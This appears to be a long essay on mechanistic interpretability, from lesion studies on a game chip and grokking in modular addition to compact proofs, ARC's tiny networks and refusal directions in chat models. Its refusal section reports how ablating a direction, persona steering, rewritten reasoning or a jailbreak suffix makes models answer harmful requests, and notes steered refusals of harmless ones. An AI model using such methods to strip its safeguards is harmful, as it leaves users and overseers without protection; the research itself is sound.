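The chip has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for instance by adding two stored numbers) and fetches the next. The games differ only in their lists of instructions. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong might belong to the circuit that adds, and the game fails without it if starting that game happens to require what the transistor contributes. Such a transistor still has a necessity of 1 and a specificity of 1, the highest possible scores, by the formulas of Barez and colleagues. A neuroscientist who found that a lesion abolished one behavior and spared two others might likewise conclude that the damaged part was for that behavior. Jonas and Kording call the finding about the transistors "grossly misleading"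 and think it unlikely to generalize to other games.

A real explanation of a transistor might be that it passes the carry from the fours column of a binary adder to the eights column. We could then predict that without it the chip would still add 1 and 2 correctly but would get 3 instead of 11 for 5 plus 6. We could make similar predictions about programs that nobody has run yet. If we know only that a transistor is a "Donkey Kong transistor", we can predict that Donkey Kong will fail again without it. We might also predict that a fourth game will still run, but that may well be false.

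Recording the chip's activity explained how it works no better than damaging it did. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they knew these transistors didn't directly control that brightness. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six components found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but knowing only about them wouldn't tell someone how the chip computes.

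The two researchers think lesioning the chip would have been more informative if they had made it repeat a single arithmetic operation, or if they had started from a theory. For example, someone who suspects that a processor contains adders can look for one.

### Is a chip a fair stand-in?

Some neuroscientists thought the comparison was unfair. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called it "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, respond variably to the same situation, and have no software separate from the hardware. Sejnowski saw no reason to expect methods for understanding an evolved brain to work on a chip designed by a small team. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and agreed that it is unclear whether current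 methods could ever reveal how the brain computes.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, adds that damage to a brain is more likely to alter behavior subtly than to stop it. Benster also describes interventions that would work on the chip. An experimenter could vary the voltages at a single transistor to learn what it does, then do the same with a few connected transistors to identify logic gates, and then move on to an adder. These are also interventions, but they target the parts and their connections, and the experimenter controls the inputs.

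A trained network is like the chip in that its weights stay fixed while it runs and the same input gives essentially the same activations. But it has no separate program, which makes it more like a brain. Training writes the behavior into the weights, so a component could specialize in refusing requests in a way that no transistor could specialize in Donkey Kong. This weakens the analogy between the chip and a model with a "refusal direction". The analogy still partly holds, because one language model carries out thousands of tasks depending on its prompt, and some of its components are probably general-purpose, like the adder.

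Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion experiment on a network that plays Space Invaders, one of the same games. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the network, which has 19 neurons. It plays badly but better than chance, with an average score of 337, against 148 for random moves. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time. Removing one neuron's connection to itself did the most damage, but removing that whole neuron, along with this connection and ten others, did almost no harm.

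The neuron was the output for "no action", and its connection to itself kept its activity low. Without that connection, input from elsewhere raised the neuron's activity until it exceeded that of the other outputs, and the player sat still and got shot. Removing the whole neuron prevented this failure. A researcher who knew only that cutting the connection ruined the game might have concluded that the connection was the source of the network's skill. Ablating a direction in a language model could similarly change behavior by removing something that normally suppresses that behavior.

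Fakhar and Hilgetag ranked the parts better by removing many combinations of them. For each part, they averaged the difference it made to the score over 1,000 random orders of removal, which is known in game theory as the Shapley value. This put the "no action" neuron first. They note that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They learned what the parts computed by following the activity of the few neurons involved.

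### A network that adds by rotation

The best-known success at recovering a mechanism involves addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It learned to answer almost all the others correctly, and they worked out the algorithm it used.

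The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, which they call a frequency, the number a becomes a × k/113 of a full turn. In radians, this is the angle wa, with w = 2πk/113. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that gives each input its starting activation, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
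3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

For 55 + 71 at frequency 14, the number 55 lies at 92/113 of a turn and 71 at 90/113. Their sum is 182/113, or 69/113 after dropping the full turn, which is exactly where the correct answer, 13, lies. But 21 lies right beside it at 68/113, so this wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore needs more than one frequency. At frequency 35, 13 and 21 are almost opposite each other on the circle, and 21 scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

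A table of the 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer. The explanation takes 22 bits, enough to pick five frequencies out of the 56 distinct ones, if we count the trigonometry as background. This comparison makes the explanation look better than it should, because "add and take the remainder" is at least as short and gives every answer. But that rule also describes a pocket calculator, so it doesn't show how this network computes the answers.

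A better test is to compactly describe something that depends on the mechanism. For each of the 12,769 sums, the network gives a raw score to each of the 113 possible answers, about 1.44 million scores in total. The rule for addition determines only which score should be highest for each sum. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted weight, accounts for 95% of the variance in all the scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with this formula, the error on new sums fell.

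Their account also implies which ablations should do damage. The loss measures error and is close to zero when the network confidently gives the right answer and about 4.7 when it guesses at random. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores raised the loss considerably, and removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, as we would expect if the rest was noise. The account also picks out ten directions in the MLP activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting these ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

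They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%. Jonas and Kording had mentioned this kind of replacement as one possible standard for understanding part of a brain, where someone describes its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for a synthetic part to take its place. Knowing that Donkey Kong needs a particular transistor is not enough to build a replacement for that transistor.

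Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP neurons contain the required products of sines and cosines, but they explained less about how neurons that only set negative numbers to zero can multiply. Yip and colleagues later found that these neurons can be thought of as carrying out numerical integration, a way of approximating the area under a curve.

### What the account predicted about training

Small networks often memorize their training examples long before they can handle new ones. This network answered all its training sums correctly after about 1,400 passes through the data but still failed on the rest. Around pass 10,000, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and from the outside the network appears to learn suddenly.

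Nanda and colleagues then looked for the final mechanism earlier in training. Using copies of the network saved throughout training, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the loss on the training sums with those frequencies removed. If the network answers a training sum from memory, removing the frequencies should barely change the loss. From pass 1,400 to about 9,400, the loss with the frequencies removed rose steadily while performance on both training sums and new ones stayed flat, so the network was coming to rely on rotation even for sums it had already memorized. Performance on new sums jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a part of training that keeps weights small, removed the remaining memorization.

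This is a real discovery that would be hard to make from the network's answers alone. But it is a weaker prediction than it may seem, because the researchers had to examine the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

A riskier prediction came from the idea that the two solutions compete. Memorizing requires larger weights with every additional example, whereas a general method needs about the same weights however many examples there are. Below some number of examples, memorizing should therefore need smaller weights than the general method. A network that has already learned the general method should then lose it when training continues on a small enough set of examples. Close to the critical number, a network should make the late jump but reach only partial accuracy. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and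 colleagues predicted both effects in 2023, under the names "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking", and confirmed them. Few people would have expected further training on addition to make a network worse at it. However, the prediction relies on two mechanisms that need different amounts of weight, and it would have been the same if the general method had involved no trigonometry. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe grokking as the most complete demonstration of this way of tracking a mechanism through training.

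The account partly applies to other networks. Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights. All four added by rotation, but each used three or four frequencies, and not the same ones. Ablating the original network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) in another network would have missed most of its mechanism. Networks can also differ in the algorithm itself. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms in transformers trained on this task. The "Clock" adds angles as described above, while the "Pizza" uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

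### Two accounts of group multiplication

Addition on a circle is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group. A network can learn to predict which single shuffle, written ab, has the same effect as shuffle b followed by shuffle a.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this with matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a, in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. According to their account, a network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the score

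score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For addition on a circle the matrices are rotations and the score becomes 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

The evidence resembled that for addition. In the most closely studied network, two representations, one using 1 × 1 matrices and the other 4 × 4, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the rest did not affect the loss. Removing the part of the MLP activations that matched the 4 × 4 version of ρ(ab) raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. Removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone had no effect, as the account implies, because by then the network should need only the product.

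Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about how it works. They argue that the network uses cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group. For example, we can sort the 120 shuffles into five blocks of 24 according to where they send the second card. If one shuffle moves a card from position 2 to position 4, and the next moves whatever is in position 4 to position 1, the combined shuffle must be in the block that sends the second card to position 1. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle without any matrices. Stander and colleagues also supported their account with causal interventions.

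Successful interventions therefore did not show which of the two accounts was right. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The matrices permute a small set of vectors inside the network. For shuffles of five cards, the main set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and multiplying by a shuffle's matrix rearranges these vectors much as the shuffle rearranges the cards. This structure includes both the matrices of the first account and the blocks of the second, since we can sort the shuffles into blocks by where they send a given vector.

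Their account also says how the network gets from the inputs to the answer. It has a neuron (or a group of neurons) for every pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, and each contributes

−(b · Mb′) × max(0, a · (b − b′))

to the score of a candidate answer. Here a is a fixed vector, and M is the matrix for the mismatch between the candidate and the right answer. If the candidate is right, M leaves every vector where it is. With vectors of length one, b · Mb′ is then 1 when b and b′ are the same vector and −1/4 when they are different. The same-vector pairs contribute nothing, because b − b′ is zero, and each of the others contributes a positive amount or nothing. If the candidate is wrong, M moves some b′ onto a different b, so b · Mb′ becomes 1 for that pair and its contribution turns into a penalty, unless the second factor happens to be zero. The right answer wins because it incurs no penalties.

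### Grading an explanation by its proof

To measure whether this account was better than the earlier ones, Wu and colleagues then used compact proofs, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend. Gross and colleagues (2024) had developed it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. The method uses a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy, as a percentage. The bound has to hold even if the explanation is false, so nobody can get a high bound just by asserting that the network is always right.

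Without an explanation of the network, a verifier can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0%, which is true of any network, or check every input, which is exact but slow. An explanation is useful if it lets the verifier guarantee an accuracy close to the true one in less time than checking every input. Proof length is proportional to the verifier's running time, so the time saved measures how much the explanation shortens the proof.

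For the shuffles, the verifier builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead in that network, then the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points and no score is off by more than 3. The lead can shrink by at most 6, so the real network must also give the right answer. If scores could be off by 6, the lead could disappear, and the verifier can't count that pair of shuffles as correct even if the real network gets it right.

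Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to build a verifier that ran three times faster than checking every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

This suggests that the earlier accounts left out something the network's accuracy depends on, not that they were false, since the unified account keeps both the matrices and the blocks. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifiers for both the earlier explanations and their own, and someone more committed to the earlier ones might have written verifiers that gave stronger guarantees. For the other 55% of the networks, Wu and colleagues could not secure the 95% guarantee with the new explanation. Those networks may compute the answer in some other way, or they may follow the same method less exactly than a proof requires.

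Proofs are demanding because they must hold in the worst case. A real network differs from any simple description of it by thousands of small deviations with no pattern. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof must hold even if they all push in the wrong direction. Gross and colleagues found that such "structureless errors" compound and are a major obstacle, even in transformers with a single layer and no MLP. They also report that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs. They suggest relaxing the guarantee to cover the typical case instead of the worst.

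### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, pursues this more relaxed approach. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand neural networks fully. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), while a large language model has billions. The largest one that ARC considered more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

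ARC uses "explanation" to mean an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running it on examples. If a network has to choose among ten positions, "10%" is such an estimate, though a poor one. ARC judges estimates in two ways. The first tests whether the deduction comes as close to the true accuracy as running the network on random inputs does, given the same amount of computing. The second, surprise accounting, adds up the bits of surprise in the explanation and in whatever it leaves unexplained. ARC considers an explanation full if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network.

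The networks that ARC studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of six regions. In four of them, checking which of two coefficients is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, the coefficients must be nearly equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The checks add up to about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimization that produced the network.

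This region-by-region method becomes impractical for longer sequences because the number of regions grows exponentially. ARC could still use it on the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers, by using approximate symmetries to avoid repeating checks. The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 internal neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. For this network, ARC instead looked for and found some meaningful features. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores the amount, if any, by which the latest exceeds it. Others store the maximum of all the numbers except one, which is useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest.

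ARC built a network by hand on this principle, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. It had made sense of 5 of the trained network's neurons, and most of the other 11 were densely connected to one another. A method that solves the task well may not be the one the trained network uses. ARC considers its explanation of the trained network incomplete because it doesn't give an adequate estimate of that network's accuracy.

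Several people took up the challenge soon after publication, and one found that removing almost any neuron sharply lowers the network's accuracy. In the chip experiment's terms, nearly every neuron is essential. This confirms that the network uses its neurons but doesn't show what it uses them for.

Someone who knows what 5 of the 16 neurons store knows a good deal about the network, and could probably predict the effect of changing one of those neurons. For many purposes that would be enough. ARC's higher standard matters when someone claims that nothing important is left to find. ARC adds that large language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to understand the small networks trained on those tasks.

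### Networks trained to have simple circuits

OpenAI's interpretability researchers have tried to make the problem easier by training language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay that argues for aiming at full understanding, compares circuits in these models with a well-known one that other researchers published in 2022. The 2022 circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. It includes more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity, and a researcher can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

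The test of these circuits is also somewhat stricter. OpenAI's researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average and check that the behavior survives. Earlier work averaged over examples of the task itself, so the average could still carry information common to all of them, such as that the next word should be a name. OpenAI's researchers remove that information by averaging over the full range of training text. Gao acknowledges that stronger tests exist and that every current method scores zero on the best ones anyone can think of. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

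The main limitation is that these are new models. Gao says the approach cannot itself scale to the most capable systems, but expects that researchers can extend it to existing models, perhaps by training a sparse model whose internal states correspond to those of an ordinary model on a narrow range of inputs. Without such a link, a circuit found in a sparse model explains how that model does a task, but is only a hypothesis about how any other model does it.

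## Refusal controlled through a single direction

Developers train chat models to answer most requests and refuse harmful ones. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that they could turn refusal off and on with one direction per model, in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers have since studied how widely the result applies and why it holds. Refusal is therefore a good case for comparing how well we can control a large model with how well we can explain it.

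### What adding and removing the direction did

The researchers tested each direction on prompts they had not used to find it. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers instead. When the researchers added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

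Counting phrases such as "I'm sorry" isn't enough to test the ablation, because a model that has broken down also stops refusing. Arditi and colleagues also had a second language model judge whether each reply was safe, and gave the ablated models ordinary tests. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics the models learn to refuse.

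Refusal is better evidence for the supporters of control than the oversized vectors that Shih and colleagues examined. To induce refusals, Arditi and colleagues added the difference between the two averages at its original size, so the change was about as large as the one that real harmful requests produce. However, they added the vector at every token at once, which is less natural.

Ablation almost completely failed to make Llama-2 70B comply with harmful requests when the model had its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation). On a benchmark of 159 such requests, the ablated model complied with 63% when it had no system prompt, but with only 4% when it had the default one. Ablated Qwen 72B complied with almost 80% either way. Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording alone does not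 explain the difference. Ablation removes the direction at every layer and token, so whatever kept Llama-2 70B from complying did not need the direction.

### Mediation as a hypothesis

The paper's title makes a larger claim, that refusal "is mediated by a single direction". A variable mediates an effect when the cause works by changing that variable. If the title is right, harmful content in a request raises the projection on the direction, and the higher projection causes later layers to produce a refusal. Adding and ablating the direction tests whether the projection affects refusal, but not whether harmful content ordinarily causes refusal by changing the projection, or whether it also does so in other ways.

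Arditi and colleagues did study the ordinary route in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They used a jailbreak, in this case a string of text added after a harmful request, to make the model answer requests that its developers had trained it to refuse. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with this string, and with a random string of the same length. The projection on the refusal direction stayed high with the random string but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the jailbreak. The eight attention heads that write most strongly to the direction normally attend to the request. With the jailbreak, they attended to the string instead and wrote much less to the direction.

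This is better evidence for mediation than steering is, because no one edited the activations. The projection onto the refusal direction fell when the model answered, as the hypothesis predicts. But the result covers only one model and one string. Arditi and colleagues call their paper "more of an existence proof" and say that the meaning of the directions remains unclear. A "refusal direction" might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name.

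The strongest version of the hypothesis has testable consequences. All kinds of refusal should depend on the same direction. Setting the projection onto that direction should determine whether the model refuses, regardless of what it has already written, and later layers should not be able to override the effect. If the direction represents harm, as many researchers assumed, then a model that answers a harmful request should have failed to recognize the harm.

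### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

To test the last of these, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones they refuse. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed markers that chat software adds after the request. At the end of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. When the model answered a harmful request, the activations therefore clustered with those of other harmful requests at the first position and with those of other answered requests at the second.

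Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so measuring refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answer "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

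Only half of this result is strong evidence. For a harmless request, "No" is the right answer, but models also use that word to refuse, so we can't tell whether the refusal direction left the model's judgment alone or simply favored the word. A reader on LessWrong objected that a model which answers "No" has not declined to answer. One of the researchers agreed that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words instead of anything deeper. An experiment in *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) avoids this problem. Researchers asked a reasoning model for help with a classification task. Steering it away from compliance produced "I cannot assist", while lowering its perception of harm produced "it is safe".

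Other models show a similar separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, reports that the cosine between the direction separating harmful from harmless requests and the change that accompanies refusal is at most 0.10 at every layer. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The harm signal is weak and peaks in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grows from a length of 2.2 in an early layer to 81.7 in a late one. Models may also begin to represent harm before refusal training. In an exploratory report on the OLMo models, harmfulness directions taken from late in pretraining, when a model only learns to predict text, modestly steered the finished chat model. Directions taken after later training began steered it much more effectively.

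The harmfulness direction has begun to meet Hacking's criterion, which favors entities that researchers can use to find out about something else. Zhao and colleagues used the direction to study why jailbreaks work. They found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high, so the model still represents the prompt as harmful when it answers. They then built a detector from the harmfulness signal. For jailbreaks that use persuasion, it identified 75% of harmful prompts in one model, whereas a separate safety model identified 17.8%. The pattern is not universal, since *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts to reply.

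Recognizing harm and refusing are therefore at least partly different variables, and the direction that Arditi and colleagues found is more closely tied to refusing. Recognizing harm could still lead to refusal through that direction, but a high projection onto it is little evidence of how the model has classified the request.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, sometimes because they lack the information or ability, or because the request presupposes that they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to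 one another than to those for missing abilities or unclear requests.

The 11 directions had similar effects on how often the model refused. Joad and colleagues assembled a test set in which the unsteered model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of those it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with each direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both kinds of prompt. The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Those from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human, while those from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the same model's refusal direction into components that match categories of request, and describes these components as affecting the vocabulary of refusals.

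Ablation gave different results. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests they should decline for reasons other than safety. On a pooled set of refused prompts, ablating a direction computed from a single category usually reversed less than a quarter of the refusals. Ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 87%, 70% and 81% of them in the three models.

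Some simple geometry accounts for much of this. Suppose that two directions, a and b, each have length one and a cosine of c. Then

- adding αa raises the projection on b by αc;
- ablating a from an activation that lies along b leaves 1 − c² of its projection on b.

When c = 0.5, steering along a at double strength affects b as much as steering along b itself, but ablating a leaves 75% of the projection on b. Strong steering can therefore make several distinct variables look like one, while ablation shows that they differ.

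The success of the pooled direction is ambiguous for the same reason. If 11 directions all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each. Ablating that average would remove 55% of the projection on every one of them, even if the model had no common refusal variable. Sparse autoencoders provide better evidence for a common variable. Using them, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that are active in many kinds of refusal, and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few. Some core features seemed to concern harm in one dataset and missing abilities in another, so it is not clear what they represent.

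The 11 sets of prompts also differed in topic and wording, which may have lowered the cosines. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fact about an invented person. A second asks for something comparable that is real but sensitive, and the other two are answerable versions of the first two. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

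Even so, the two kinds of refusal differ. A classifier that Son and colleagues trained to recognize safety refusals was 81–86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that a model first commits to refusing and determines the reason in later layers.

Even for harmful requests alone, more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for cones of such directions, where a cone contains every sum of a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. This fits with proofs that steering vectors are not unique, so "the refusal direction" is one choice among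 many. The claim that some single direction is enough to change most refusals still holds.

### Refusals that continue in the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering still controls refusal when the model can draw on this text. They took 100 harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model normally refused. They then steered the model towards compliance and varied how they treated the chain of thought.

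| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The last row is the most informative. The model complied with almost half of the requests because it was given a different chain of thought, even though no one altered its activations while it answered. The original chain of thought also made steering less effective, since the steered model complied more often without that chain of thought. The projection at the end of the request is not enough to predict these differences.

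Refusal may still depend on the direction in this experiment. A chain of thought can affect the answer only through the activations that the model computes from it. The steering acted at one layer, so the original text may have raised the projection again in later layers. If so, the final step to refusal might still depend on the direction, although the model would be reaching its decision over several hundred words. Ablating the direction at every layer while keeping the original text could test this. Yang and colleagues also did not test which parts of the reasoning mattered. The original text tended to contain ethical arguments that the steered text left out, but the researchers did not check this across all the samples or try removing those arguments. The 70% is also hard to interpret, because a model trained to reason before answering may behave oddly without a chain of thought.

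### A persona that suppresses refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested whether something else in the model can override the refusal direction. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from prompts that told the model to be compliant or the opposite. Adding this direction cut refusals in Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 2% of 313 harmful prompts, and in Qwen 2.5 7B from 69% to 32%. However, 56% of Llama's steered replies were incoherent and only 42% complied, so counting only refusals would have made the control look more precise than it was.

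The persona direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, though a long vector at such an angle still lowers the projection on the refusal direction somewhat. Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back while the persona was active. In Llama, adding it at an early layer left refusals at 3%. Adding it at one late layer raised them to 43%, and at two late layers to 66%. They conclude that the model still computes refusal but the persona keeps it from being expressed. This means the persona acts at later layers than those that compute the refusal signal, even though their title puts refusal downstream of persona.

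They brought refusals in Llama back to 97% by ablating the persona direction, whereas ablating a random direction left refusals at 2%. The 97% result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ablated the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undoes the addition. Ablating it two layers later restored refusals to 86%, and four layers later to 50%. These results are more informative because they suggest that the effect stays concentrated along the direction for a few layers and then spreads into other parts of the activations.

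Zhong and Li added the persona at a late layer, so it could only affect refusal late in the model. A user who talks a model into a compliant role might affect refusal much earlier. Zhong and Li describe their finding as a mediator, not a full circuit. Still, it counts against the idea that a strong refusal signal is enough to make a model refuse, since adding such a signal at an early layer in Llama had almost no effect.

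### Tracing the steering vector forward

Craver's standard calls for the steps on both sides of the direction. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced those that come after it. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and made steering vectors in three ways:

- Difference in means, as Arditi and colleagues had done.
- Next-token prediction, which adjusts a vector until the steered model is likely to write a set of example replies.
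- Preference optimization, which adjusts a vector until the steered model prefers the desired reply in each of a set of contrasting pairs.

They compared all three in Gemma and Llama but used only difference in means in Qwen.

Activation patching normally compares two prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the model on the same text with and without the vector, and looked at each point in the reply where the two runs would choose different next words. Their score, m, is the model's raw score for the steered run's word minus its raw score for the unsteered run's word. They wanted to know how much m would rise if a single connection between two components carried its steered value while everything else stayed normal. Testing up to 195,865 connections one by one would take too long, so they used an estimate:

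effect of a connection ≈ (steered value − normal value) · (average gradient of m)

The gradient measures how quickly m changes when the input to the receiving component changes slightly. They averaged it over ten steering strengths, up to full strength, because the model does not respond linearly to steering.

They then built a circuit from the connections with the largest effects and measured its faithfulness:

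faithfulness = (m with only the circuit steered − m unsteered) / (m fully steered − m unsteered)

Suppose steering raises m from −4 to 6. If steering only the connections in the circuit raises m from −4 to 4.5, the faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 0.85, which is the level they required.

About 10% of the connections were enough to recover the steering effect in Gemma (900 of 8,790), 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The remaining connections together recovered almost none of it. These figures include only connections from the steered layer onwards, since the vector cannot affect earlier ones. The effect is clearly concentrated, but the circuits are not short explanations. Just listing the 900 connections in Gemma's circuit takes about 4,200 bits, and listing Qwen's takes about 80,000, without describing what any connection does.

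The most surprising result was that the three vectors' circuits shared most of their connections, even though the vectors pointed in quite different directions. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, though two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The circuits overlapped by about 90%, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the size of the smaller circuit. Two unrelated circuits that each contained a tenth of the connections would overlap by about 10%.

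Circuits can share most of their connections and still function differently, so Cheng and colleagues also steered with one vector through the circuit found for another. This preserved most of the effect, whereas random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of it. Setting 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero also preserved most of its effect, and the most important entries overlapped across the three methods more than expected by chance.

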